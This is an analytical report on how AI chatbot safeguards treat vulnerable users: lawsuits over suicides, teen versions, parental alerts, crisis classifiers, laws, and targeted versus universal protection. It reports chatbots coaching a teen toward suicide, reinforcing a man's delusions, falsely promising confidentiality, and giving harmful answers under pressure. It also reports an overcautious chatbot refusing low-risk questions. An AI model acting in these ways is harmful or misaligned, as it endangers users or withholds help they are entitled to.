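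Adam Raine was 16 when he died in spring 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people close to him. If they are right, the chatbot took the place of conversations that might have helped him. Laura Reiley believes the same happened to her daughter Sophie, who was 29.

A California court has since combined the Raines' case with others for pretrial proceedings in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits by December 2026. The families argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because OpenAI put emotional intimacy before safety. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which the strict rules of product liability would not apply. One plaintiff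 is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), he says the chatbot led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general also announced separate suits in October 2026, with many claims resembling those that states had recently settled with Meta.

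These cases could decide who pays for harm, but they are weak evidence that teenagers are more susceptible than adults. About two thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, so many of those who die by suicide would have used one even if chatbots had no effect on suicide risk. Some of the cases also involve adults. The court's coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raines' suit alongside one brought by Allan Brooks, the man ChatGPT persuaded that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet.

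### Older people

Older people use chatbots much less than younger people do. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of Americans aged 65 and over had used a chatbot to search for information, compared with 54% of those under 30. But older people who become attached to a chatbot may stay attached. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for a year and found that older participants later used chatbots slightly more intensively, and slightly more for companionship, than younger participants with similar habits at the start.

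Some of the better evidence on companion devices predates modern chatbots. In a 2013 trial in New Zealand, Hayley Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned 40 residents of a care facility to sessions with Paro, a robotic seal, or to their normal activities. Loneliness fell more in the Paro group. Residents also talked to each other about the seal, so part of the benefit may have come from human company. Paro does not speak, so the trial did not test the effects of agreement.

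Claims for talking companions can rest on much weaker comparisons. In 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among older people using ElliQ, a conversational tabletop device. There was no comparison group, so the figure could partly reflect regression to the mean, gratitude for a free device and contact with program staff. A better trial would compare ElliQ with a weekly phone call from a person, or with lessons in making video calls, which have reduced older people's loneliness in several programs.

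Like other isolated people, a housebound older person could benefit from a chatbot's company, or be harmed if it gives them bad advice about their medication and nobody notices. We can't tell from age alone which is more likely, and a safeguard based on age would treat a housebound 70-year-old the same as one who sees friends every day.

### Two grounds for age rules

People who want to treat minors differently can argue that minors are more susceptible than adults, or that they lack the capacity to consent to a risk. It is plausible but unproven that minors are more susceptible, though the argument about consent would apply even if they were not.

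Even if 13-year-olds and adults were equally susceptible to harm from an assistant, an adult who knows about the risk can decide that the assistant is worth it. A 13-year-old may be unable to weigh a future harm against an enjoyable evening, and the law generally does not let children accept serious risks on their own. Researchers follow the same principle. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a parent had to consent before a child could take part, and the children then gave their own agreement (assent).

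The consent argument applies only if there is a risk to consent to, so it would not justify withholding a chatbot that did children more good than harm. It also doesn't determine which protections children need. Someone has to decide that for them, and should count the benefits as well as the dangers. Parents are the obvious people to do this, but they often don't have the information they need. In Pew's survey, about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

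The ability to understand a chatbot's flattery also develops gradually. A 17-year-old can understand most of what an adult can, but a 12-year-old probably cannot. A single age limit is easy to apply but will be too strict for some teenagers and too lenient for others.

The two arguments also justify protecting different people. If protection is based on susceptibility, it should follow the evidence, which might mean covering 20-year-olds or leaving out most 16-year-olds. The consent argument generally applies only until adulthood. Old age alone doesn't make it apply again, since most older people can decide for themselves, and dementia calls for an individual assessment. Giving competent adults extra protection against their wishes therefore needs a different justification, however lonely they are.

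## Which safeguards already differ by user?

Companies and lawmakers already treat some chatbot users differently, mostly by age. A few safeguards respond to signs of crisis in a conversation or to long sessions, and some depend on the user's choice. Hardly any depend on whether someone is lonely or isolated.

### Sorting users by age

The most elaborate age-based safeguard is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. It is the ordinary ChatGPT with extra settings, filters and instructions for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) and its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company decides who gets it as follows:

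1. Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes straight into the teen version.
2. A model also estimates whether each account belongs to a minor, using signals such as general topics of conversation, times of day and the age of the account. It can overrule the birth date a user gave.
3. If the model predicts that the user is under 18, the account moves to the teen version.
4. An adult who ends up there by mistake can send a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI then removes the restrictions and stops estimating that person's age.

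When the company is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the safer version, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

The teen version of ChatGPT limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It is also meant to prevent attachment to the chatbot. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that the chatbot should not call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the chatbot.

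These rules address content and attachment more than agreement. A chatbot could follow all of them and still tell a 15-year-old that a quarrel was entirely her friend's fault. But the rules may well reduce attachment, since adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment felt less close to the chatbot that denied having feelings.

OpenAI's age-detection system misclassifies both minors and adults. Sherwood News cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, which would give those minors the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, some of whom see the request for identification as an invasion of privacy.

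For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested how ChatGPT sorts users by age, using accounts registered to adults. None switched to the teen version over many days, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The testers may not have used ChatGPT at the times or in the ways that a 13-year-old would, so the result doesn't give an error rate for real teenagers, but it does show that telling the chatbot your age may not be enough to switch the account.

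The institute also ran the same prompts on teen accounts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but it still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person. After the launch, it failed to refer users to crisis services in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted it. Some protections had become worse, although a change in the underlying model over the same weeks could also have caused that. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. (Its funders include makers of some of the products it tests.)

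### Character.AI's ban and its bankruptcy

Character.AI went further and stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It announced the change in October 2025, limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day at first, and ended their access to it in late November. They could still use its tools for making videos and stories. To determine users' ages, the company combined its own estimates with outside verification.

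A ban removes exposure on that platform if the company identifies minors correctly. Its effect on their well-being is harder to establish, because teenagers may have moved to ChatGPT or a less cautious companion app, and some may have lost companionship they valued. Researchers could compare people who turned 18 just before the ban with people who turned 18 just after it. The groups should be similar, except that one had access to the chatbots for longer. Lies about age would make the comparison less reliable, and the results would be weak evidence of the ban's effect on 13-year-olds.

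The ban left the records of earlier conversations in place. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its accounts and chat logs up for sale. State attorneys general claimed that the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) cites a court filing in which a character posing as a therapist promised a tester that anything shared would stay between the two of them.

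Character.AI's user data will go to the buyer in its bankruptcy sale, except for the accounts and data of under-18s, according to the company's announcement of the auction result. The announcement also says that the service will continue and that the winning bid was more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In early December, the company agreed to sell what remained of its business to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC (Dent, 2026, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). The Justice Department's bankruptcy trustee and many of the states asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026).

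That exception is a substantial protection, but like the ban, it depends on the company sorting users correctly by age. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the company never noticed, her conversations could go to the buyer. A lonely 40-year-old's conversations could too, because the exception doesn't cover adults. The data on offer also included "risk scores" for users, according to a second article by Dupré (2026). A company that tries to identify vulnerable people creates a record of who they are, which it may later sell.

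### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. In December 2025, it described a system that flags accounts when users say they are younger, so that staff can review and disable them. Claude therefore has no teen version to test, and a minor who doesn't disclose their age uses the adult version.

Google lets teenagers use Gemini with extra content protections, and in 2025 it began offering Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts and can turn Gemini off. Common Sense Media rated both versions "high risk" that September, largely because they seemed to be the adult product with safety features added.

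In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls, but would let them keep using its general assistant. This limits which product teenagers can use more than what they can use it for, because they can still turn to the assistant for company. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those for AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

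### Warning parents

ChatGPT can also alert a parent when a teenager seems to be in danger, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. First, one of them invites the other to link accounts, and the other accepts. If an automated system then detects signs of serious self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks for acute distress and decides whether to notify the parent. If they do, the parent gets a warning and links to support but cannot read the conversation.

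OpenAI has since widened the alerts. In July 2026, it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager for conversations about violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026). *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (Youth AI Safety Institute) reports that OpenAI added alerts about disordered eating with the teen version.

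The alerts cover only families who link their accounts, and a teenager can unlink at any time, although the parent is then told. Teenagers who get on badly with their parents may be the least willing to link. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the adolescents drawn to a friendlier chatbot had poorer family relationships. The alerts could therefore miss many of the teenagers who rely on chatbots most.

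Two groups tested the alerts in autumn 2026 and found that alerts often failed to arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. The system sent two alerts across a set of 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

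Most of the 450 prompts may not have called for a separate alert, so two in 450 is not a success rate. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of them warranted a crisis resource, which is a lower bar than contacting a parent. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is stronger evidence of failure. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take several hours while it checks the parent's identity, and that it aims to send alerts within an hour once accounts are linked. The testers answered that some of their accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

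The second test makes the delay a less convincing explanation. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, set up accounts for four fictional 13-year-olds in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada. It linked each to a parent's account and waited at least a day (Brinsa, 2026, *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*). Researchers then used each account to ask the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, starting a new conversation every time.

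The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the Irish parent later received another. The American and Canadian parents received none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days. No parent received an alert about eating disorders.

The institute had suspected that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, because its testers received alerts only on accounts with weeks of such history. The British and Irish alerts show that a long history isn't always necessary, unless OpenAI changed the system between the tests. The questions were the same in all four countries, so their wording can't explain why only two parents received alerts. With only one account per country, the difference could be due to regional settings, the judgment of individual reviewers or chance.

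Neither test measured false alarms. A system that contacted parents after every mention of suicide would have passed both tests, but it might also have revealed private conversations that posed no danger and taught teenagers not to confide in anyone. To judge the alerts, outside researchers would need to know how many conversations reached the reviewers and what the reviewers decided.

The center also classed 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers (41%) as harmful. Researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 requests, for instance by saying it was for homework or fiction, and got harmful answers to 49 of them, bringing the total to 98 of 120 (82%). Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that many harmful answers came with warnings or crisis resources.

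These percentages show how well the safeguards held up against a determined user, not how often an ordinary teenager gets a dangerous answer. All four accounts belonged to 13-year-olds, so without adult accounts for comparison, the test cannot show whether teenagers got safer answers than adults would have. OpenAI objected that the center does not apply its method consistently across AI products. The results may still have consequences in court. Oregon sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of endangering children and misleading parents, and the center says its earlier research is helping the state's case, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

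### Signs of crisis in adults' conversations

For adults, safeguards depend mainly on what they say. When someone appears suicidal, the main assistants try to discourage self-harm and direct the person to a crisis line. In September 2025, OpenAI began passing conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason longer before answering. Anthropic uses a classifier to detect possible suicide risk in Claude conversations and shows a banner with sources of help.

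This kind of safeguard applies to everyone but takes effect only when someone shows signs of danger, so the company does not need to know who is lonely or has a diagnosis. However, it may miss people who hide their distress, and people with delusions, such as Allan Brooks's belief that he was saving the internet, may not sound distressed at all.

OpenAI's own figures, described earlier, suggest that its updates much improved ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations, but long conversations remain a weakness. In an earlier assessment, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT handled short exchanges well but its safeguards weakened as conversations went on, especially when teenagers built elaborate scenarios. This kind of safeguard may therefore give the least protection to the people who talk to a chatbot most.

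### Letting adults choose someone to contact

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes a version of the parental alert that adults can set up for themselves. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the automated system later flags a conversation about suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person. Trained reviewers then decide whether the situation is serious. If it is, the contact receives a short message that suicide came up in a worrying way, with a suggestion to check in, but does not see the conversation. OpenAI aims to review these cases in less than an hour, according to Heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*.

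The feature could help people like Sophie Rottenberg, whose parents and best friend did not know how ill she was. But she would have had to choose a contact in advance, and someone determined to keep a secret might refuse to choose one, or might stop confiding in the chatbot after the first warning.

The option to name a contact is least useful to the most isolated people, who may have nobody to name. OpenAI could offer them a crisis service volunteer as a contact, if a service agreed, though a stranger would know much less about them than a friend.

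### Breaks and time limits

Some safeguards depend on how long or when a person uses the chatbot. OpenAI introduced break reminders for long sessions in August 2025. The teen version encourages a break after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Teenagers and parents can also set "quiet hours", when ChatGPT is unavailable.

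Unlike reminders, which are easy to ignore, quiet hours prevent use. They could protect sleep, which may matter for someone at risk of psychosis or mania. But a parent has to set them up, or a teenager has to want them, and they do not block other chatbots.

Session length is also a poor guide to dependence. A woman who spends 40 minutes every evening confiding in ChatGPT instead of calling her sister would never see a reminder that appears after 90 minutes, while a student writing an essay might see several. Researchers could easily test reminders by showing them to a random half of heavy users and measuring sleep, time with other people and loneliness as well as minutes in the app.

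### What the law requires

American states have mostly combined basic rules for everyone with stricter ones for minors. The table covers four laws in force in the United States and the European Union.

| Law | In force since | Rules that cover adults | Extra rules for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | February 2025 | Bans AI that exploits certain vulnerabilities and is likely to cause significant harm | Age is one of the vulnerabilities |
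| Utah HB 452 | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and suppliers may not sell users' health information | None |
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Companions need a protocol for suicidal users and must remind people that they are not human | None |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Companions need a protocol for suicidal users and must disclose that they are AI if someone could be misled | Break reminders and limits on sexual content |

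New York's law requires the reminder at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California requires a reminder every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors, and that reminder must also suggest taking a break. Someone who talks to a companion for less than three hours at a time will never see the three-hour reminders.

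The definitions in these laws matter more than the timing because they determine which chatbots are covered. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, so it may not apply to a general assistant. California's law covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, which could include ChatGPT, but exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A narrow reading of these definitions would leave out most people who seek support from AI.

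From July 2027, California's law requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. These reports may provide useful data, but the number of referrals will not show how many users needed one or whether they got help. People harmed by a violation of the law can also sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

In 2026, Washington and Oregon passed their own companion-chatbot laws, which take effect in January 2027. Both restrict techniques meant to keep minors emotionally attached. In Congress, the GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go further and bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Companies would have to verify every user's age, which would burden adults too. Linthicum reports that experts at a Stanford workshop favored checking age once on the device instead of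 in every app, but no trusted outside system can yet do this at scale.

None of these American laws gives extra protection to lonely or mentally ill adults as a group. Utah's comes closest because it covers mental health chatbots, whose users are more likely than others to be unwell, but its rules don't depend on who is using the product.

The European rule is different because it concerns vulnerability itself. It prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The rule applies even if the company didn't intend to distort anyone's behavior. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so the rule could protect someone with schizophrenia whose chatbot exploits their delusions to keep them talking.

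The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret a "specific social or economic situation" as something like extreme poverty or migration status, and exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. According to the guidelines, another part of Article 5, which bans harmful manipulation of any user, may still apply. A lonely adult in Europe therefore has the same protection as everyone else, unless they also have a disability or belong to another protected group. Ordinary sycophancy would probably not violate either rule, because someone would have to show both a material distortion of behavior and significant harm.

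China's approach comes closest to protecting dependent adults directly. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship. Providers would have to help older users set up an emergency contact and could not offer them AI that imitates their relatives. Everyone would see a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

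The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. These duties would protect some lonely adults whom American and European laws do not single out, but a provider would have to monitor all its users' emotions to find them.

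## Would protecting only vulnerable users prevent more harm than protecting everyone?

Protecting only vulnerable users would probably not prevent more harm than protecting everyone if the same safeguard works for everyone and has little downside for most users. Each vulnerable user may face a greater risk, but there are far fewer of them than other users, and a company will fail to identify some. Targeting works better when a safeguard is too strong or too expensive to give to everyone, or when it would take something valuable from people who don't need protection.

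### Many people at small risk

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished two ways of preventing disease. In a high-risk strategy, doctors look for the people most likely to fall ill and treat them (Inoue, 2025, *The High-benefit Approach*). In a population strategy, such as tobacco control, a government tries to lower everyone's risk a little.

Rose pointed out that a strategy targeting only high-risk people can miss most cases. In one of his examples, Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, at 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had so many babies that they accounted for about half of all cases. Mothers aged 40 and over had at least 18 times the risk and accounted for 13% of cases.

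Agreeable assistants could cause a similar pattern of harm. Suppose 1,000 people use one, and it raises the risk of distress by 3 percentage points among 100 vulnerable users and by 1 point among the other 900. It would cause 3 extra cases among the vulnerable users and 9 among everyone else. A safeguard that halves the effect would prevent 6 cases if everyone got it. If only vulnerable users got it, and the company identified 70% of them, it would prevent about one (70 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.05). Even if the company identified them all, it would prevent only 1.5.

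The drawback is what Rose called the prevention paradox: a measure can do a population a lot of good while offering each person very little. In the example, an ordinary user wouldn't notice that the safeguard had lowered their risk by half a percentage point, but might well notice that the assistant had stopped praising them. Stephen John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* gives minimum alcohol prices and routine prescription of statins as controversial examples of such policies.

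Rose also warned that a cause can be hard to see when everyone is exposed to it. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only susceptibility would vary. Similarly, if every popular assistant flatters its users, surveys may show which kinds of people do badly without showing that flattery is a cause.

### When targeting wins

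The table shows results under different assumptions. The universal safeguard halves the assistant's effect on everyone, whether that effect is good or bad. The targeted safeguards reach 70 of the 100 vulnerable users and nobody else. One targeted safeguard halves the effect on those 70 users, and the stronger one removes it.

| Effect on risk: vulnerable users (points) | Effect on risk: others (points) | Cases prevented by universal safeguard | Cases prevented by targeted safeguard | Cases prevented by stronger targeted safeguard |
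|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | 6 | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| +30 | +1 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 21 |
| +3 | +0.1 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| +3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| +3 | −1 | −3 | 1.05 | 2.1 |

As long as the assistant doesn't benefit anyone, a targeted safeguard cannot prevent more harm than an equally strong universal one, which protects the same users and everyone else. With these group sizes, the stronger targeted safeguard prevents more harm only if the assistant harms vulnerable users more than 22.5 times as much as others. The experiments on flattery give little reason to expect such a large difference in how flattery affects ordinary quarrels and opinions. A difference that large is more plausible for psychosis or suicide, since most people's risk is close to zero.

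In the bottom row, the assistant's agreeableness comforts most users and lowers their risk. Halving it for everyone prevents 1.5 cases among vulnerable users but causes 4.5 among the rest. In this scenario, protecting only vulnerable users prevents more harm if agreeableness lowers other users' risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, or one person in 1,000. A universal safeguard should therefore reduce unwarranted agreement without making the assistant less kind.

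Caution can also withhold useful answers. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. On prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave harmful answers 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for six general models. But when asked questions about suicide that clinicians had rated very low risk, Ash answered directly only about 5% of the time, while three GPT-5 models always answered them. Ash's caution may be sensible for a therapy app, but a student or a worried parent could lose a lot of useful information if every assistant were as cautious.

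The table also counts every case equally. If vulnerable users become suicidal while others handle a quarrel badly, a targeted safeguard could prevent more harm even if it prevents fewer cases. In the top row, the stronger targeted safeguard prevents more harm than the universal one if a vulnerable user's case is more than 7.5 times as bad as anyone else's. Many people would consider a suicidal crisis more than 7.5 times as bad as a badly handled quarrel.

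Doctors often focus on high-risk patients because their time is limited. Counselors' time is also limited, but a company can train a less sycophantic model once and give it to everyone.

### High risk does not guarantee high benefit

A company that protects only some users has to choose which ones. The users most likely to come to harm may not be the ones a safeguard helps most.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compared these ways of choosing, using data from trials at the City University of New York. In 2017, the university sent a random half of 25,167 students extra reminders to renew their applications for financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the university had reminded only half the students, chosen in different ways.

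Reminding the students least likely to apply would have raised the application rate from 36.5% to only about 38.5%, less than a third of the possible gain. Choosing students at random would have achieved half that gain, and choosing those with the largest estimated effects would have achieved 68% of it, raising the rate to 41.2%. Athey and colleagues think a reminder does little for students who are very unlikely to apply and works best for those already close to applying.

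Their best method captured about 75% of the gain. It assumed that a reminder multiplied every student's odds of applying by the same factor, which produces the largest effect for students with close to a 50% chance of applying. If the factor is 1.3, for example, a 50% chance rises to about 57%, while a 5% chance rises only to about 6%. This simple method did better than a causal forest, whose estimates were noisy even with this many students.

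The same assumption leads to a different conclusion about rare harms. Hardly any users have a 50% risk of a suicidal crisis, so nearly everyone is at the low end of the range, where people at higher risk gain more. If a safeguard cut everyone's risk by the same proportion, someone with a risk of 1 in 100 would gain about 100 times as much as someone with a risk of 1 in 10,000. Targeting by risk then makes sense, although Rose's point still applies. If 1% of users had 100 times everyone else's risk, they would account for only about half of the crises.

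Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach*, found a similar gap between risk and benefit in medicine. They used data from two trials that randomly assigned 10,672 patients to intensive or standard blood pressure treatment. Treating everyone whose systolic pressure was at least 130 reduced the three-year risk of cardiovascular problems by an average of 1.65 percentage points. Treating everyone who was predicted to benefit by a causal forest, a machine-learning method, reduced it by an average of 9.36 percentage points.

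The second figure looks too large to accept as it stands. According to Inoue, intensive treatment cut cardiovascular risk by 25% in one of the trials. At that rate, patients would need a three-year risk of about 37% for it to fall by an average of 9.36 percentage points. Either the treatment worked much better than usual in the chosen patients, or the forest overestimated the treatment's effect. The researchers say the approach needs further validation. The more modest finding, that treatment did not benefit about a fifth of the patients with blood pressure of 130 or more, is easier to believe. Inoue also says in a UCLA article that many people without high blood pressure benefited.

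Inoue also describes research in Britain and Japan in which people with a high genetic risk of heart and metabolic disease were generally not the ones whose risk rose most with smoking or obesity. This resembles the distinction between baseline risk and susceptibility among chatbot users.

The best group to target also depends on the outcome. When Oregon gave some low-income residents public health insurance, blood pressure improved most among people who had previously spent little or nothing on healthcare, while depression fell most among older people who already had serious health problems. The effect of a chatbot safeguard could also differ between users. A suggestion to call a friend might help someone who has been neglecting their friends, but do nothing for someone who has none. The person without friends may be at higher risk and need more help, but of a different kind.

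### Finding people in crisis

Any targeted safeguard needs a way to identify its users, and rare conditions are hard to detect reliably. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is in crisis. (OpenAI's weekly estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent is 1.5 in 1,000.) A detector flags 90% of people in crisis, which is its sensitivity, and correctly clears 99% of everyone else, which is its specificity. Among a million users:

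- 1,000 people are in crisis. The detector flags 900 of them and misses 100.
- 999,000 people are not in crisis. The detector flags 1% of them, or 9,990.
- It therefore flags 10,890 people, of whom 900, or 8%, are in crisis.

For half the flags to be correct, the detector's specificity would have to be about 99.91%. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, the classifier had usually underestimated the content's severity. The company was adjusting the thresholds. Lower thresholds catch more of these cases but also produce more false alarms.

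Repeated checks make false alarms more common. If the detector checked everyone weekly and its errors were independent, a person who was never in crisis would have a 41% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as novelists who write gloomy plots.

### How accurate are the classifiers?

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) compared a filter made by Verily, a health technology company, with general moderation tools. Stamatis and colleagues tested a language model that looked for suicide and self-harm risk in real conversations with Ash. The last column of the table shows what both studies' results would mean if 1 in 1,000 messages or conversations involved a crisis.

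| Detector | Test data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 1,800 simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 11% |
| Verily filter | 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset | 98.2% | 85.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 1,800 simulated messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 30% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset | 88.2% | 89.9% | 0.9% |
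| Language model checking Ash | 600 real conversations | 100% (6 of 6) | 99.2% | 11% |

The simulated test was fairly easy. About 91% of its crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, and its harmless messages covered subjects like appointments and insurance. A real detector has to distinguish someone who is suicidal from someone who says their job is killing them. On the NVIDIA messages, more than 99% of both tools' alerts would be false at this rate of crisis. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for Verily, conclude that a person still needs to check the filter's alerts.

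The test on real conversations is more relevant but small. Clinicians found only six cases in the 600 conversations, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The model flagged 11 conversations and was right about six of them, or 55%. That is much better than the 11% in the example, because cases were ten times as common on Ash. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI.

Predicting who will be harmed later is harder than recognizing a crisis now. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies, most of them using health records. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. In the general population, even a fairly good algorithm would be correct for only 0.1% of the people it flagged for suicide. The researchers conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate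 to use in deciding who gets treatment. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports similar limits for self-injury, with a pooled sensitivity of 51% and specificity of 96%.

Loneliness is common, so a smaller share of flags would be false than with an equally accurate classifier for a rarer condition. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that had recognized signs of loneliness in Reddit posts with about 90% accuracy. If it were 90% accurate for both lonely and other chatbot users, and one user in five was lonely, about 69% of its flags would be correct. It may be less accurate with chatbot users, because its training posts came from a forum for lonely people, who say more about their loneliness than someone asking for a recipe. Even a perfect loneliness detector would not identify the users most susceptible to an agreeable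 assistant.

Age is also easier to screen for because minors are not rare. According to the press report mentioned earlier, ChatGPT's system classed about 12% of minors as adults, so it correctly identified about 88%. If a tenth of users were minors and the system wrongly flagged 5% of adults (both figures invented), about two thirds of its flags would be correct. Adults who are wrongly flagged can fairly easily reverse the mistake by proving their age, and OpenAI says their accounts stay active in the meantime.

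### Which responses can tolerate mistakes?

In the example with 10,890 flags, the detector wrongly flags about 11 people for each person in crisis it finds. Responding to the flags therefore does more good than harm only if it helps a person in crisis more than about 11 times as much as it harms someone flagged by mistake.

Offering a gentler reply or a helpline number easily passes this test. Most people who didn't need the number will ignore it, and it might save the life of someone who did. But a person who gets a crisis message whenever they mention a bad day may stop confiding in the assistant. Asking directly what they meant would often be better, because their answer also helps correct the mistake.

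Suspending accounts would fail the test because it would cut off 9,990 people who were not in crisis, along with 900 who were in crisis and might have nobody else to talk to. Calling the police would be worse. An unexpected visit could frighten or endanger people, including those in crisis, and the possibility of one could discourage others from asking for help.

Human review can make a stronger response more reasonable. If reviewers recognized 90% of the real cases and dismissed 95% of the false ones, they would confirm 810 people in crisis and about 500 who were not, so 62% of the confirmed cases would be correct. That might justify contacting someone the user had chosen in advance, but it would be a poor basis for sending the police. A service with a billion users would have to review nearly 11 million people, so it would need a stricter detector to select cases for review, and that detector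 would miss more people in crisis.

### When the safeguard does the harm

A safeguard can also hurt the vulnerable users it correctly identifies, particularly if it changes or removes an AI companion they are attached to. Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company altered, restricted or ended an AI companion. In 15 of them, the company acted for safety or regulatory reasons, a category the researchers define broadly enough to include copyright claims and app-store rules.

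For 19 of these cases, the researchers examined 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used posts about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for wider trends. After an average change, the odds that a post contained suicidal expression immediately rose by 11.5%, though the 95% interval ran from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%. The odds of anxiety rose by 10.1% and those of stress by 5.8%, though the rise in stress then gradually faded.

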